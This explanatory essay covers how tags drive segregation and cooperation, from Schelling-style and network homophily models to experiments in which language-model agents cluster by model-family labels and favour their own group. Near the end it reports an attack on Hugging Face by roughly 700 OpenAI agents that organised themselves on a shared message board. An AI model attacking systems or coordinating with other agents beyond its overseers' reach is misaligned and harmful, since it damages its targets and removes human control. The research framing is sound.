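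Universal cooperation did best against ethnocentric cooperation when there were many tags, the cost of cooperating was low, and empty sites were scattered or only moderately clustered. This held for a range of starting conditions, including ones that favoured other strategies.

The number of tags matters because agents lose a lot by refusing outsiders in the snowdrift game. Suppose there are ten equally common tags, agents meet at random, and everyone is ethnocentric. An ethnocentric agent cooperates with a tenth of its partners and earns 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 on average. It gets nothing from the rest, because neither side shovels and both stay stuck. A universal cooperator earns the same 0.25 from its own tag, plus 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from shovelling alone for the rest, for a total of 2.05. In the donation game, with the same benefit and cost, the ethnocentric agent would earn 0.2 and the universal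 cooperator would lose 0.7, because helping a refuser brings it nothing.

The arrangement of empty sites changes how many neighbours agents have and which parts of the population are in contact. Scattered empty sites interrupt contacts almost everywhere, while clustered ones leave large areas intact. In the simulations, this can influence which strategy wins even when the same amount of habitat is lost. But in the snowdrift game an agent profits from helping someone who refuses to help in return, so the advantage of universal cooperation may not carry over to situations where unreturned help is a loss.

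## Sorting by tag in networks

A network consists of agents and the ties between them, such as friendships or phone calls, and an agent's neighbourhood is everyone it has a tie with. An agent can therefore get different neighbours by changing its ties, without having to move as it would on a grid.

Schelling's result does not depend on the grid. *Segregation in Networks* tested mild preferences about neighbours in several kinds of network, including small-world networks, which add a few distant ties to many local ones, and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many ties. The populations segregated about as much as on a grid. Agents that can choose their ties can segregate without a threshold.

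### Dropping ties to unlike agents

Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011), in *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, modelled agents that never look for similar partners but are slightly more likely to drop dissimilar ones. Each agent has a fixed attribute, which can be a point on a scale instead of one of two tags. The distance between two agents ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are as different as possible. At each step, the model picks a tie at random, and the pair drops it with probability p times their distance, where p measures their aversion to difference. If they drop it, one of the two, chosen by coin toss, forms a tie with an agent picked at random from the whole network, so the number of ties stays constant.

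To analyse the process, Henry and colleagues divided distances into equal classes and assigned a small distance even to identical agents, so that any tie can break. New ties fall into every class equally often because agents pick new partners at random. But ties in the third class break three times as often as ties in the first, so the network settles when the third class holds a third as many ties as the first.

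| Distance between partners | Ties in a random network | Ties after the network settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 12% |

Henry and colleagues proved that a large network reaches these proportions regardless of its initial ties or the value of p. Aversion multiplies every tie's chance of breaking by the same factor, so it affects only the speed. With the four classes in the table, the process must examine each tie about three times to close most of the initial gap if p is 1, and about 58 times if p is 0.05.

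The degree of segregation depends on how finely agents distinguish one another. With 100 classes instead of four, the share of ties spanning at least half the maximum distance falls from 52% to 14%, because the most similar pairs almost never separate. Distinct groups appear when the agents' attributes are clustered. If the attributes are spread evenly along the scale, each agent still has similar partners, but the network has no clear division.

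The proof also assumes that attributes never change. *Homophily, influence and the decay of segregation in self-organizing networks* reports that even a minute influence of partners on each other's attributes overcomes the tendency towards segregation. The original result therefore applies better to skin colour than to opinions or accents.

The claim that the strength of aversion is irrelevant also needs qualifying, because ties in this model break only because of difference, while people also lose touch for other reasons. A simplified version, worked out here rather than in the paper, separates the two causes. Agents in two equal groups drop every tie at a rate q, and drop ties across groups at an additional rate p. When a tie breaks, one of the two partners forms a new tie with a random agent, who shares its tag half the time.

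Let s be the same-tag share. The network loses same-tag ties at a rate qs and replaces them at half the rate at which all ties break. These are equal when

qs = ½[q + p(1 − s)], which gives s = (p + q)/(p + 2q).

| Extra rate for ties across groups | Same-tag share | Sorting on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | one half | 0 |
| p = q | two thirds | 1/3 |
| p = 4q | five sixths | 2/3 |
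| q = 0 | all ties | 1 |

With two distance classes, the model by Henry and colleagues also gives two thirds, because ties across groups then break twice as often as ties within them, as they do when p = q. If ties never break for other reasons, any aversion produces complete separation. Otherwise, the degree of separation depends on how strong the aversion is relative to ordinary turnover. Reaching the 80% that Schelling found on his board requires p = 3q, which means that ties across groups break four times as often as ties within them.

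A weak aversion also works slowly. If p is 1% a month and q is zero, the gap between the same-tag share and 100% halves about every eleven and a half years.

### Choice and chance

In both models, agents pick new contacts without regard to tag, and all the sorting comes from the ties they drop. Real people may also prefer new friends from their own group, or meet them more often. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) describes an American high school where 51% of the students were white and 38% were Black. In both groups, 85% of friendships were with members of the same group. On the scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for Black students, but we cannot tell from these figures alone whether preference or opportunity produced them.

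To separate preference from unequal chances of meeting, the economists compare making friends to attending a party. Students befriend the people they meet and leave when another friendship is no longer worth the time. Students who value friends of their own race more highly stay longer and make more friends if they meet many people of that race. The economists therefore infer preference from how the number of friends students make changes with the racial mix of the people they meet, and unequal chances of meeting from how far that mix differs from the mix at the party.

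The same economists applied this method to 1994–95 survey data from 84 American high schools in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship* (2010).

| Students | Value of a friend of another race, compared with one of their own | Own race among people met, if it makes up half of those looking for friends |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 90% | 91% |
| Black | 55% | 91% |
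| Hispanic | 65% | 76% |
| White | 75% | 50% |

By these estimates, raising the own-race share of the people a student meets from 20% to 90% gives a Black student 63% more friends but an Asian student only 9% more. Asian students had mostly Asian friends largely because they met mostly Asian students. White students showed no bias in meeting, so in the model their same-race friendships come from preference and from their numbers. Meeting bias was stronger in schools with more than 1,000 students, which may offer more opportunities to self-segregate.

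The method separates choice from chance less cleanly than the table suggests. Students may choose the clubs and activities where they meet others of their own race, but the method counts these meetings as chance. It also assumes that students befriend everyone they meet, so if a Black student in a mostly white school makes few friends because white students are unwelcoming, the method attributes this to the Black student's own preference.

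### Friends of friends

People also meet through their existing friends. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed a large university community over time. Very similar people were more likely than average to form new ties with each other, but shared contacts and settings strongly limited whom they could choose.

Suppose two groups are equally large and 80% of each agent's friends share its tag. A friend's friend then has a 68% chance of sharing the agent's tag, since both steps can stay within a group (0.8 × 0.8) or both can cross between groups (0.2 × 0.2). This is higher than the 50% for a random new contact but lower than the 80% among existing friends. Researchers have disagreed about whether meeting through friends increases segregation partly because some compare it with random meeting and others with existing friendships.

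Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, a preprint of an article published in 2020, argued that triadic closure amplifies a small bias toward one's own tag. In their model, an agent considers either a friend of a friend or a random member of the network as a new contact. The agent is more likely to accept a candidate with its own tag, and an accepted candidate replaces an existing contact. Suppose agents accept 70% of candidates with their own tag and 30% of others. If all candidates are random, the same-tag share of contacts settles at 70%. The rule implies that this share rises to 75% if half of the candidates are friends of friends, and to about 83% if four in five are. If all of them are, the two groups separate completely. Each new same-tag tie makes it more likely that the next friend of a friend will share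 the agent's tag.

Asikainen and colleagues fitted this model to real networks to estimate the strength of people's own bias. For links between political blogs and for a large Facebook network of students, the estimated bias was up to about 60% weaker than the mix of ties suggested. The 60% figure applies only if all new ties come through friends of friends. The estimates also assume that the network has settled and that no other process affects it.

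Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, object that the agents in this model favour their own tag even when choosing among friends of friends. They prove that in a large random network where same-tag ties are more common than chance, introducing a randomly chosen pair of people with a mutual friend reduces segregation, because many such pairs have different tags. In the example above, if half of the new ties come from random meetings with the same bias and half from unbiased introductions, the same-tag share settles at 61% instead of 70%. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) shows that in growing networks, the contacts of older members approach the mix of the whole population if the search through contacts is unbiased.

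Even when agents favour their own tag, whether meeting through friends amplifies segregation seems to depend on the model. In simulations of growing networks, *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* reports that meeting through friends had no effect on segregation when agents favoured their own tag both in these introductions and elsewhere, and reduced it when introductions were unbiased.

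Abebe and colleagues also proved that introducing friends of friends integrates a segregated network less than adding random ties does. In the simplified model above, where agents keep dropping unlike contacts, the same-tag share at p = q is 67% if agents replace lost contacts at random and about 70% if half of the replacements are friends of friends. If all replacements are friends of friends, the groups gradually separate completely, even though agents choose among friends of friends without regard to tag. This calculation supports Henry and colleagues, who expected such introductions to speed up segregation in their own model.

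### Cooperation in networks

Dropping contacts with the other tag does not by itself give agents more helpful partners. In the simplified model, sorting on the scale from 0 to 1 is p/(p + 2q). By the earlier formula, strategy assortment is this value times ρ², the squared correlation between tag and strategy. With b = 3 and c = 1, if 90% of red agents and 10% of blue agents cooperate, helping gives the higher payoff once p is greater than about 2.2q. If the proportions are 80% and 20%, p has to exceed 25q.

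Agents could instead drop contacts that do not help, as Aktipis's agents do, which requires no tags. Suppose half of the agents are cooperators and half are egoists, and ties between cooperators break at a rate q while all other ties break at 5q. By the same kind of calculation, again not taken from the literature, 62.5% of ties eventually join two cooperators, 25% join a cooperator and an egoist, and 12.5% join two egoists. Strategy assortment is exactly one third, so both strategies earn 1.5 per contact. But cooperators have three times as many contacts, so they earn three times as much in total.

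People who can see others' tags and conduct use both to choose their ties. In the experiment in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members can prevent the emergence of political segregation in cooperative networks*, participants could form and drop ties. In all three conditions that involved politics, they were more likely to propose ties to people on their own political side. This tendency was weakest when they could see how others had treated people on both political sides. The networks became more clustered in every condition, but not always more segregated by politics, so close-knit groups can form without dividing people by tag.

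Networks can also change the outcome when their ties are fixed. Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009), in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, applied Hammond and Axelrod's rules to fixed scale-free networks with about a million sites. They also tried two-parent reproduction and networks with one-way ties.

| Network | Ethnocentric | Egoist | Universal cooperator | Help others only |
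|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 77% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Scale-free, two-way ties | 71% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Scale-free, two-way ties, two parents | 43% | 41% | 4.5% | 11% |
| Scale-free, one-way ties | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |

The figures in the second row add up to only 92%, so at least one is probably a misprint. Ethnocentric agents are still the largest group when ties run both ways, though egoists are more common than on the grid. Having two parents may weaken the link between tag and strategy, since offspring could inherit their colour from one parent and their strategy from the other, but Lima and colleagues did not test this explanation. With one-way ties, each strategy makes up about a quarter of the population. Immigrants with random traits arrive in the same proportions, so selection seems to have had almost no effect, probably because agents often cannot receive help from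 those they help.

Helping only outsiders is a rare strategy in most of these networks, but it can do well if offspring receive random tags instead of inheriting them. Flaig and Houy call this strategy heterophily, which usually means having ties with unlike others, but their agents live on a full grid and never choose their neighbours. When the benefit of helping was 4.2 times the cost, about 40% of agents helped only the other tag if tags were random, compared with about 10% if tags were inherited. Egoists were still more common, at about 50%, and the result held only within a narrow range of settings.

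When tags are random, agents that help their own tag and agents that help the other tag earn the same on average. But in simulations with only these two strategies, agents that helped the other tag had 1.12 offspring each in the first generation, and those that helped their own had 0.88. Flaig and Houy attribute the difference to how an agent's payoff varies with its neighbours' payoffs. Agents compete with their neighbours to fill nearby sites. Two neighbours with the same tag receive help from the same agents around them, so they tend to do well together. An agent that helps its own tag therefore probably helps its strongest rivals, while one that helps the other tag helps weaker ones. The advantage disappeared when agents had four neighbours instead of eight, which fits this explanation, because adjacent agents on a four-neighbour grid have no neighbours in common.

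## Sorting among AI agents by model and label

In simulations like Schelling's or Hammond and Axelrod's, the modeller writes the rule for how agents respond to tags. A language-model agent has no such rule. It is a program that describes its situation in words to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and acts on the reply. Some systems combine agents that run on models from different developers, and agents can learn which model another agent runs on from their instructions, the agent's name or its message headers. The model's name then works as a tag, although nobody has told the agents to respond to it.

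### Two games that reward no split

Del Giudice and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether AI agents sort by tag. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families, mainly Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, such as three agents from each of three families, and others had unequal numbers, such as four, three and two.

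In each round, every agent casts a vote and sends a short message to two others of its choice. It sees only the messages addressed to it. The agents play one of two games:

- In Leader Election, the group succeeds when one candidate has at least three-quarters of the votes, which is seven out of nine.
- In Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another. A removal takes about two-thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds once it has shrunk to the original size of its smallest family.

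A group fails if it runs out of rounds. The limit was 20, or 30 for Exclusion with 25 agents.

The rules don't reward splitting. The whole group succeeds or fails together, so no agent gains from a leader of its own family or loses by being removed, and agents have no private goals. But the instructions may hint at a reason to take sides. In Leader Election, agents read that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders, which could make it seem important who wins. In Exclusion, the target size matches the size of a family, so keeping one family and removing the rest is an obvious plan once agents can see which family each agent belongs to.

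The researchers changed only what agents knew about each other's models. Some groups saw no labels, and others saw every agent's true model family. In a third version, the researchers shuffled the family names so that each agent believed it belonged to the wrong family and the others saw the same false name. They also ran the true and shuffled versions with a colour, such as teal or maroon, in place of each family name.

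To find clusters, they calculated how often, for each pair of agents, the second agent's next vote matched the vote the first had just reported to it. They compared this rate for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. Pairs that never made contact counted as zero, so the comparison reflects both whom agents wrote to and whom they followed.

A separate algorithm divided the agents into clusters without using the labels. The researchers scored how well these clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. They ran each experiment 50 times and counted a group as split only if both measures passed their statistical tests.

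### Agents follow the label, even a false one

The experiments covered 12 combinations of game, group size and balance, each with true family names, shuffled family names and no labels. Agents split along the visible label in all 24 labelled experiments, but did not split by family in any of the 12 unlabelled ones.

| What agents saw | What the clusters are compared with | Match in Leader Election | Match in Exclusion |
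|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

These scores are not same-tag shares, but the agreement figures allow a rough conversion, which the researchers did not make themselves. In balanced groups of nine with true labels, agreement was about 2.5 times as strong within families as between them in Leader Election, and 4.7 times as strong in Exclusion. Each agent has two peers from its own family and six from others, so its own family accounts for about 45% of its agreement in Leader Election and 61% in Exclusion, compared with 25% if it ignored labels. These shares correspond to 0.27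 and 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1. Schelling's board reached about 0.6 when agents wanted half of their neighbours to be like them.

With shuffled names, the clusters passed the tests for true families in only two experiments, both with unbalanced groups of nine. Del Giudice and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the group sizes. When three families have four, three and two members, every agent can get a false name, with the number of each name unchanged, only if all members of one family get the same false name. Agents that sort by name then also seem to sort by model.

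The agents had little besides labels to sort by, because models are poor at recognising themselves. When asked without a label, four models named their own family in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated the false name 78% of the time and gave the true one 11%. Text from a model's own family was slightly more predictable to it than text from other families, whatever the labels, but this similarity of style was too weak to form clusters in the unlabelled groups.

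Colours worked as well as family names, and in Exclusion they produced stronger clusters. The split therefore doesn't depend on what a model has learned about the reputation of Qwen or GPT. People behave similarly in minimal group experiments, where they favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

No single model family caused the effect. When the researchers repeated some experiments without Gemma, agents still split by visible label, but the clusters were weaker. Giving all models the same randomness settings also made little difference.

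When agents in groups of 12 had true labels, about 60% of their messages in Leader Election and over a third in Exclusion named a model family or its developer. Without labels, none did. In one game with false names, a Qwen model that had been told it was Gemma urged others to back a GPT candidate against a Qwen-led coalition.

### What the split costs

The table compares groups that saw no labels with groups that saw true ones. Averaged over both games, true labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%. Failed runs count as using every round. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it.

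| Game | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
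| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

The averages for success and rounds leave out the last row, where the game was nearly impossible even without labels.

Voting by family slows a group down. If nine agents from three equal families play Exclusion and always vote as blocs, two families together have the six votes needed to remove the third family one member at a time. Removing one of the remaining six agents then takes four votes, but each family has only three, so the game is stuck until an agent votes against its own family. Most real groups got past this point, so their agents cannot have voted strictly as blocs.

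The researchers also gave groups the 198 graduate-level questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. Each group elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. Agents now had a good reason to judge one another by their answers, but they still clustered by visible label. True labels reduced the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of twelve.

Del Giudice and colleagues tested a few open-weight models in text games where the group had to reach a common decision. They did not test proprietary models or more complicated tasks. They describe the harm as a loss of "cooperation", but they measured whether the group reached agreement. Agents in these games never have to give anything up to help another, whereas in the donation game they do.

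### Majorities from the same family

Two other studies suggest that a label can have a modest effect on a single agent's decision. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how 12 open-weight models respond to peer pressure. Each model answered questions with one correct answer and was shown seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials.

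When the peers carried the name of the model's own family, conformity rose to 16.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Ten of the 12 models conformed more, and one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, lowered the average. Without it, the rise is 4.4 percentage points and highly significant, though a result that depends on removing an outlier after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a test on all 12 models.

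Labeling the peers as outsiders had a clearer effect. Conformity fell to 6.9% when the label said they were GPT models. Models were therefore more than twice as likely to follow their own family as to follow GPT, mainly because they discounted GPT. This could produce clusters like those of Del Giudice and colleagues even if agents had no special trust in their own family, because an agent that ignores advice from other families will end up agreeing mostly with its own.

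Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more often to a wrong majority from their own group when one member of the other group gave the correct answer. Average conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. The groups were defined by model family, by whether members were labelled AI or human, or by an arbitrary division into blue and green. In a mixed group of agents, a correct objection from the other group could therefore make agents more likely to adopt the majority's mistake.

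Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. An own-group majority raised it to 8.1% and an other-group majority lowered it to 5.6%, but neither change was significant. The agents of Del Giudice and colleagues also reasoned before voting, but they split anyway. Reasoning may help most when a model can work out the answer by itself, which is impossible when electing a leader and difficult for questions as hard as those in GPQA-Diamond.

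### Favouritism when giving has a cost

Agents give up nothing when they vote or state an opinion. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examines what happens to favouritism when agents must give something up for it. Each society had eight agents running on the same model, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents with single decisions, hiding the labels or the history of earlier rounds in some of them. The main experiments covered 15 OpenAI models and about 4,400 societies.

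In one version of the test, agents had to give away all ten points. A label alone, with no history, was then enough to produce strong favouritism. Among the 12 models that showed a sizeable effect, an agent typically gave its own group about six points more than the other. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median gap fell to about two. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.6 points to 2.3.

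Part of the original effect seems to come from the wording. In the version where the agent gives up nothing by choosing, the instructions include a sentence stating that it receives nothing either way. When Chen deleted this sentence, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen thinks that a choice with no sacrifice encourages a model to act out group membership, and that having to give something up largely stops this. Voting requires no sacrifice in the games of Del Giudice and colleagues, so agents might split less if they had to give something up to support their own family.

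Even with a cost, favouritism returned once agents had a shared history. On 11 of the 15 models, ten rounds of interaction widened the gap by about 3.5 to 8 points, and agents also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism almost vanished when agents had seen everyone share equally, and it reversed on all 15 models when they had seen their own group favour the other. The agents had apparently learned how their group behaves and done the same.

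The label mattered less when agents knew how an individual had behaved. Chen gave them a history in which a member of their own group had been stingy to them and a member of the other group had been generous. The 11 stronger models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. The stronger models responded to conduct more than to tags, much like the tit-for-tat agents in the model of De and colleagues.

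Some recent models showed no favouritism after real interaction. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. But both favoured their own group by more than five points when given an invented history in which each group had favoured itself. With the same history, Claude Opus 5.5 showed a gap of less than one point, though it did copy a group that favoured outsiders.

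These results depend on how the researcher words the task. Rewriting the instructions as plain prose removed the effect of history on some small and medium-sized models. On GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero. On nine stronger models, the effect persisted across all four wordings that Chen tried.

### Agents that can change groups

Chen also gave agents a chance to move, which brings the experiment closer to Schelling's model. Three groups of four agents started with very different wealth, visible to all. After ten rounds, each agent received an offer to join another group for free and keep its wealth. On eight of the 15 models, no agent accepted, and on six more at most 10% did. The poor hardly ever moved to a richer group. Their usual explanation for staying was that members of their own group had returned their support.

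Inviting agents to join another group had more effect than allowing them to leave their own. When the richest other group invited them, at least 93% of agents running on two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, moved, as did about half of those running on two other models. Almost no agents running on several stronger models moved.

Agents did leave if their own group treated them badly. In another experiment, two members of an agent's group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with them. The agent now had to give up three of its ten points to leave, but on 14 of 15 models at least 92% of agents did so. On 13 models, no agent gave up points to leave if nothing bad had happened. As in Aktipis's model, agents left because of how others treated them.

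After moving, agents generally favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. But the stronger models gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one, so an agent can change its tag at once without gaining the standing that normally goes with it.

These moves were between groups, not positions on a map, so they do not show whether agents would sort in space. All agents in a society ran on the same model, but they still came to favour those with their own label.

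### Language models on Schelling's grid

Two studies have put language-model agents into versions of Schelling's model, but neither tests whether the agents prefer neighbours with their own tag. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, one agent on a 20 by 20 grid uses a language model to read descriptions of its neighbours and classify each as similar or different. The other agents use the ordinary rule. The language model only does the counting, and the agent moves according to the same 70% threshold as the others.

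The population behaved as it did without the language model, although the simulation took much longer. This is unsurprising, since only one of about 320 agents used the model. In a more useful preliminary check, some of the smaller models failed simple tests of whether two agents were similar, or became unusable when they had to classify several neighbours in a row. Results from a grid full of such agents could differ from Schelling's because of these errors alone.

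Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) let every agent choose where to live in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. They placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each. The agents have no tags and care only about how crowded their block is. An agent is most satisfied, with a score of 1, in a half-full block. Its satisfaction falls as the block gets emptier or fuller, and it falls faster as the block gets emptier.

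Agents therefore face a conflict between their own interests and everyone else's. Suppose one block has 20 residents, who score 0.8 each, and another has 30, who score 0.9 each. If a resident of the emptier block moves to the fuller one, its score rises to 0.88. The 19 neighbours it leaves behind drop to 0.76 each, and the 30 it joins drop to 0.88. The mover gains 0.08, while the others lose a total of 1.36.

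Agents running on o1-mini, o3-mini or Qwen2.5-7B mostly put their own satisfaction first, but acted less selfishly when they could read and post on a public message board. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek models consistently chose what was best for everyone, even when it left them worse off. The study provides no evidence about sorting by type, because its agents have no types. Its results suggest that knowing an agent's model could help predict its behavior.

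### Networks that agents form

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) built networks one member at a time. A language model played each newcomer, which had one assigned attribute, such as being liberal or conservative, male or female, or over or under 30. The model saw a random sample of 50 members, with their attributes and numbers of connections, and picked three to connect to. The researchers did this with four models, growing each network to 350 members.

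When given only each member's number of connections, the models picked the members with the most. Once given attributes, they favoured people like themselves. For most attributes, between 80% and almost 100% of ties joined members of the same category, compared with 50% under random choice. Political orientation divided the networks most strongly. Gender had a weaker effect, at about 70%, because newcomers playing men often chose women.

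The strength of homophily also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini built networks that were almost completely separated by nearly every attribute, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted strongly by politics but little by gender. The attributes came from instructions to play human members of a social network, so the results may reflect what the models have learned about people. The experiment did not test whether agents prefer partners that run on the same model.

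Chirper.ai is a social platform where all the users are language-model agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed about 7 million posts that 32,000 of these agents made from April 2023 to May 2024. Most started with a short written personality, and they could then post, reply and follow one another without human involvement.

The researchers measured the similarity of two agents by converting their posts into lists of numbers that represent the posts' meaning, averaging each agent's lists, and comparing the averages. Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. Agents could have become alike after connecting, so the researchers also looked at the moment when one agent began to follow another. Even then, agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar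 agent.

Connected agents were also about six times as similar after a year, even when they had started without a personality. The content of posts is therefore an unstable tag, since agents change it in response to those they follow. We can't tell from it whether agents that run on the same model follow each other more often.

Moltbook is a more recent platform where both AI agents and humans take part. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped who replied to whom among 17,417 agents. They compared this network with versions in which they rewired the replies at random but kept each agent's number of ties. The real network was divided into more distinct communities than the rewired ones.

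Distinct communities are not evidence of homophily, because they could form around topics, for example, with agents of every kind in each. Hou and Ji did not measure how similar the agents were or which models they ran on. They add that people choose the agents' instructions and goals, so some of the structure may come from those choices or from the design of the platform.

Replies on Moltbook were also reciprocated less often than in human networks, and a tenth of the agents received almost half of all incoming ties. The lack of reciprocity matters for cooperation because ethnocentric strategies lost their advantage in simulations by Lima and colleagues when ties ran only one way.

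### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend not showing agents which model the others run on. The software that coordinates the group can keep this information for assigning tasks and tracing errors, and agents can see a description of what each of the others can do. In the experiments, unlabelled groups had no family clusters, finished sooner and succeeded more often.

Hiding the labels may not be enough once agents have met repeatedly and learned each other's groups, unless their names change too. In Chen's experiments, agents kept favouring their own group after Chen removed the labels, because they remembered which individuals belonged to it. When Chen also gave these individuals new names, favouritism disappeared on 14 of 15 models.

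New names also erase reputations. An agent that cannot recognise others cannot avoid those that have exploited it, and stronger models in Chen's experiments made good use of records of past behaviour. Hiding only the model's name from the start preserves reputations and removes a tag that agents follow whether or not it is true.

Even hiding the label would have a drawback if agents of one family were reliably more helpful than others, because helpful agents would have more trouble finding one another. Whether the label predicts helpfulness is a separate question from whether agents sort by it.

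### Would a label of origin predict conduct?

Sorting by tag brings helpers together only where the tag predicts strategy, as it does among relatives on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. Copies of one model resemble relatives because they share all their parameters. An accurate label of an agent's model could therefore predict its strategy, much as common descent does on the grid. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

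Some results support sorting by model. In the study by Li and colleagues, whether agents gave up their own satisfaction for others depended on the model. In Chen's study, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. Someone who knew which model an agent ran on could have made a fair guess at its generosity.

But agents with the same parameters may behave differently. After ten rounds together, agents on nearly all of Chen's models kept no more than 2.8 points, which removed much of the difference between models. The message board changed how selfishly some of Li and colleagues' agents behaved. Different instructions can also make two copies of a model act differently. A selfish copy of a helpful model is like the first egoist in a family of helpers on the grid, except that instructions can change behavior immediately, while mutations are rare.

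A recent attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also gives reason for caution. According to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, cited by Del Giudice and colleagues, roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents that had started independently organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had assigned. Agents from one developer can evidently work together on a large scale, but around 500 of these agents did not join in.

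False labels further weaken the link between tag and strategy. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 90% of one and 10% of the other cooperated, the same-tag share was 80%, and the benefit was three times the cost. Strategy assortment was just high enough for helping to be advantageous. Suppose the groups are model families and some agents in each carry the other's name. Agents sort by the names they see, so the same-tag share stays at 80%.

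| Agents with a false label | Cooperators among agents labelled as the helpful family | Strategy assortment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 86% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Helping is no longer advantageous once about one label in thirty is false. The experiments with shuffled names suggest that agents would not notice the false labels and would keep clustering just as strongly. A label typed into an agent's instructions is also easy to fake, so an egoist could adopt the name of a helpful family.

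Evidence on cooperation within and between such clusters is missing. Del Giudice and colleagues recorded votes, and agents that vote alike do not necessarily help each other. Soffer and colleagues only had models answer questions. Chen measured agents giving up points for others, but the agents were all copies of a single model, and the experiment assigned their partners. The recipient gained only one point for each point given, so giving created no surplus, unlike in the donation game.

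A direct test would combine these designs. Agents from several families would play the donation game with partners they choose themselves, under true, shuffled or absent labels. Researchers would record every act of help, so they could measure same-tag share and strategy assortment separately and compare helping within and across clusters. If agents clustered equally under true and shuffled labels, but cooperators met one another more often only under true ones, a shared model would have the same effect as shared descent on the grid. If strategy assortment stayed near zero under both, sorting would not have made helping any more worthwhile.
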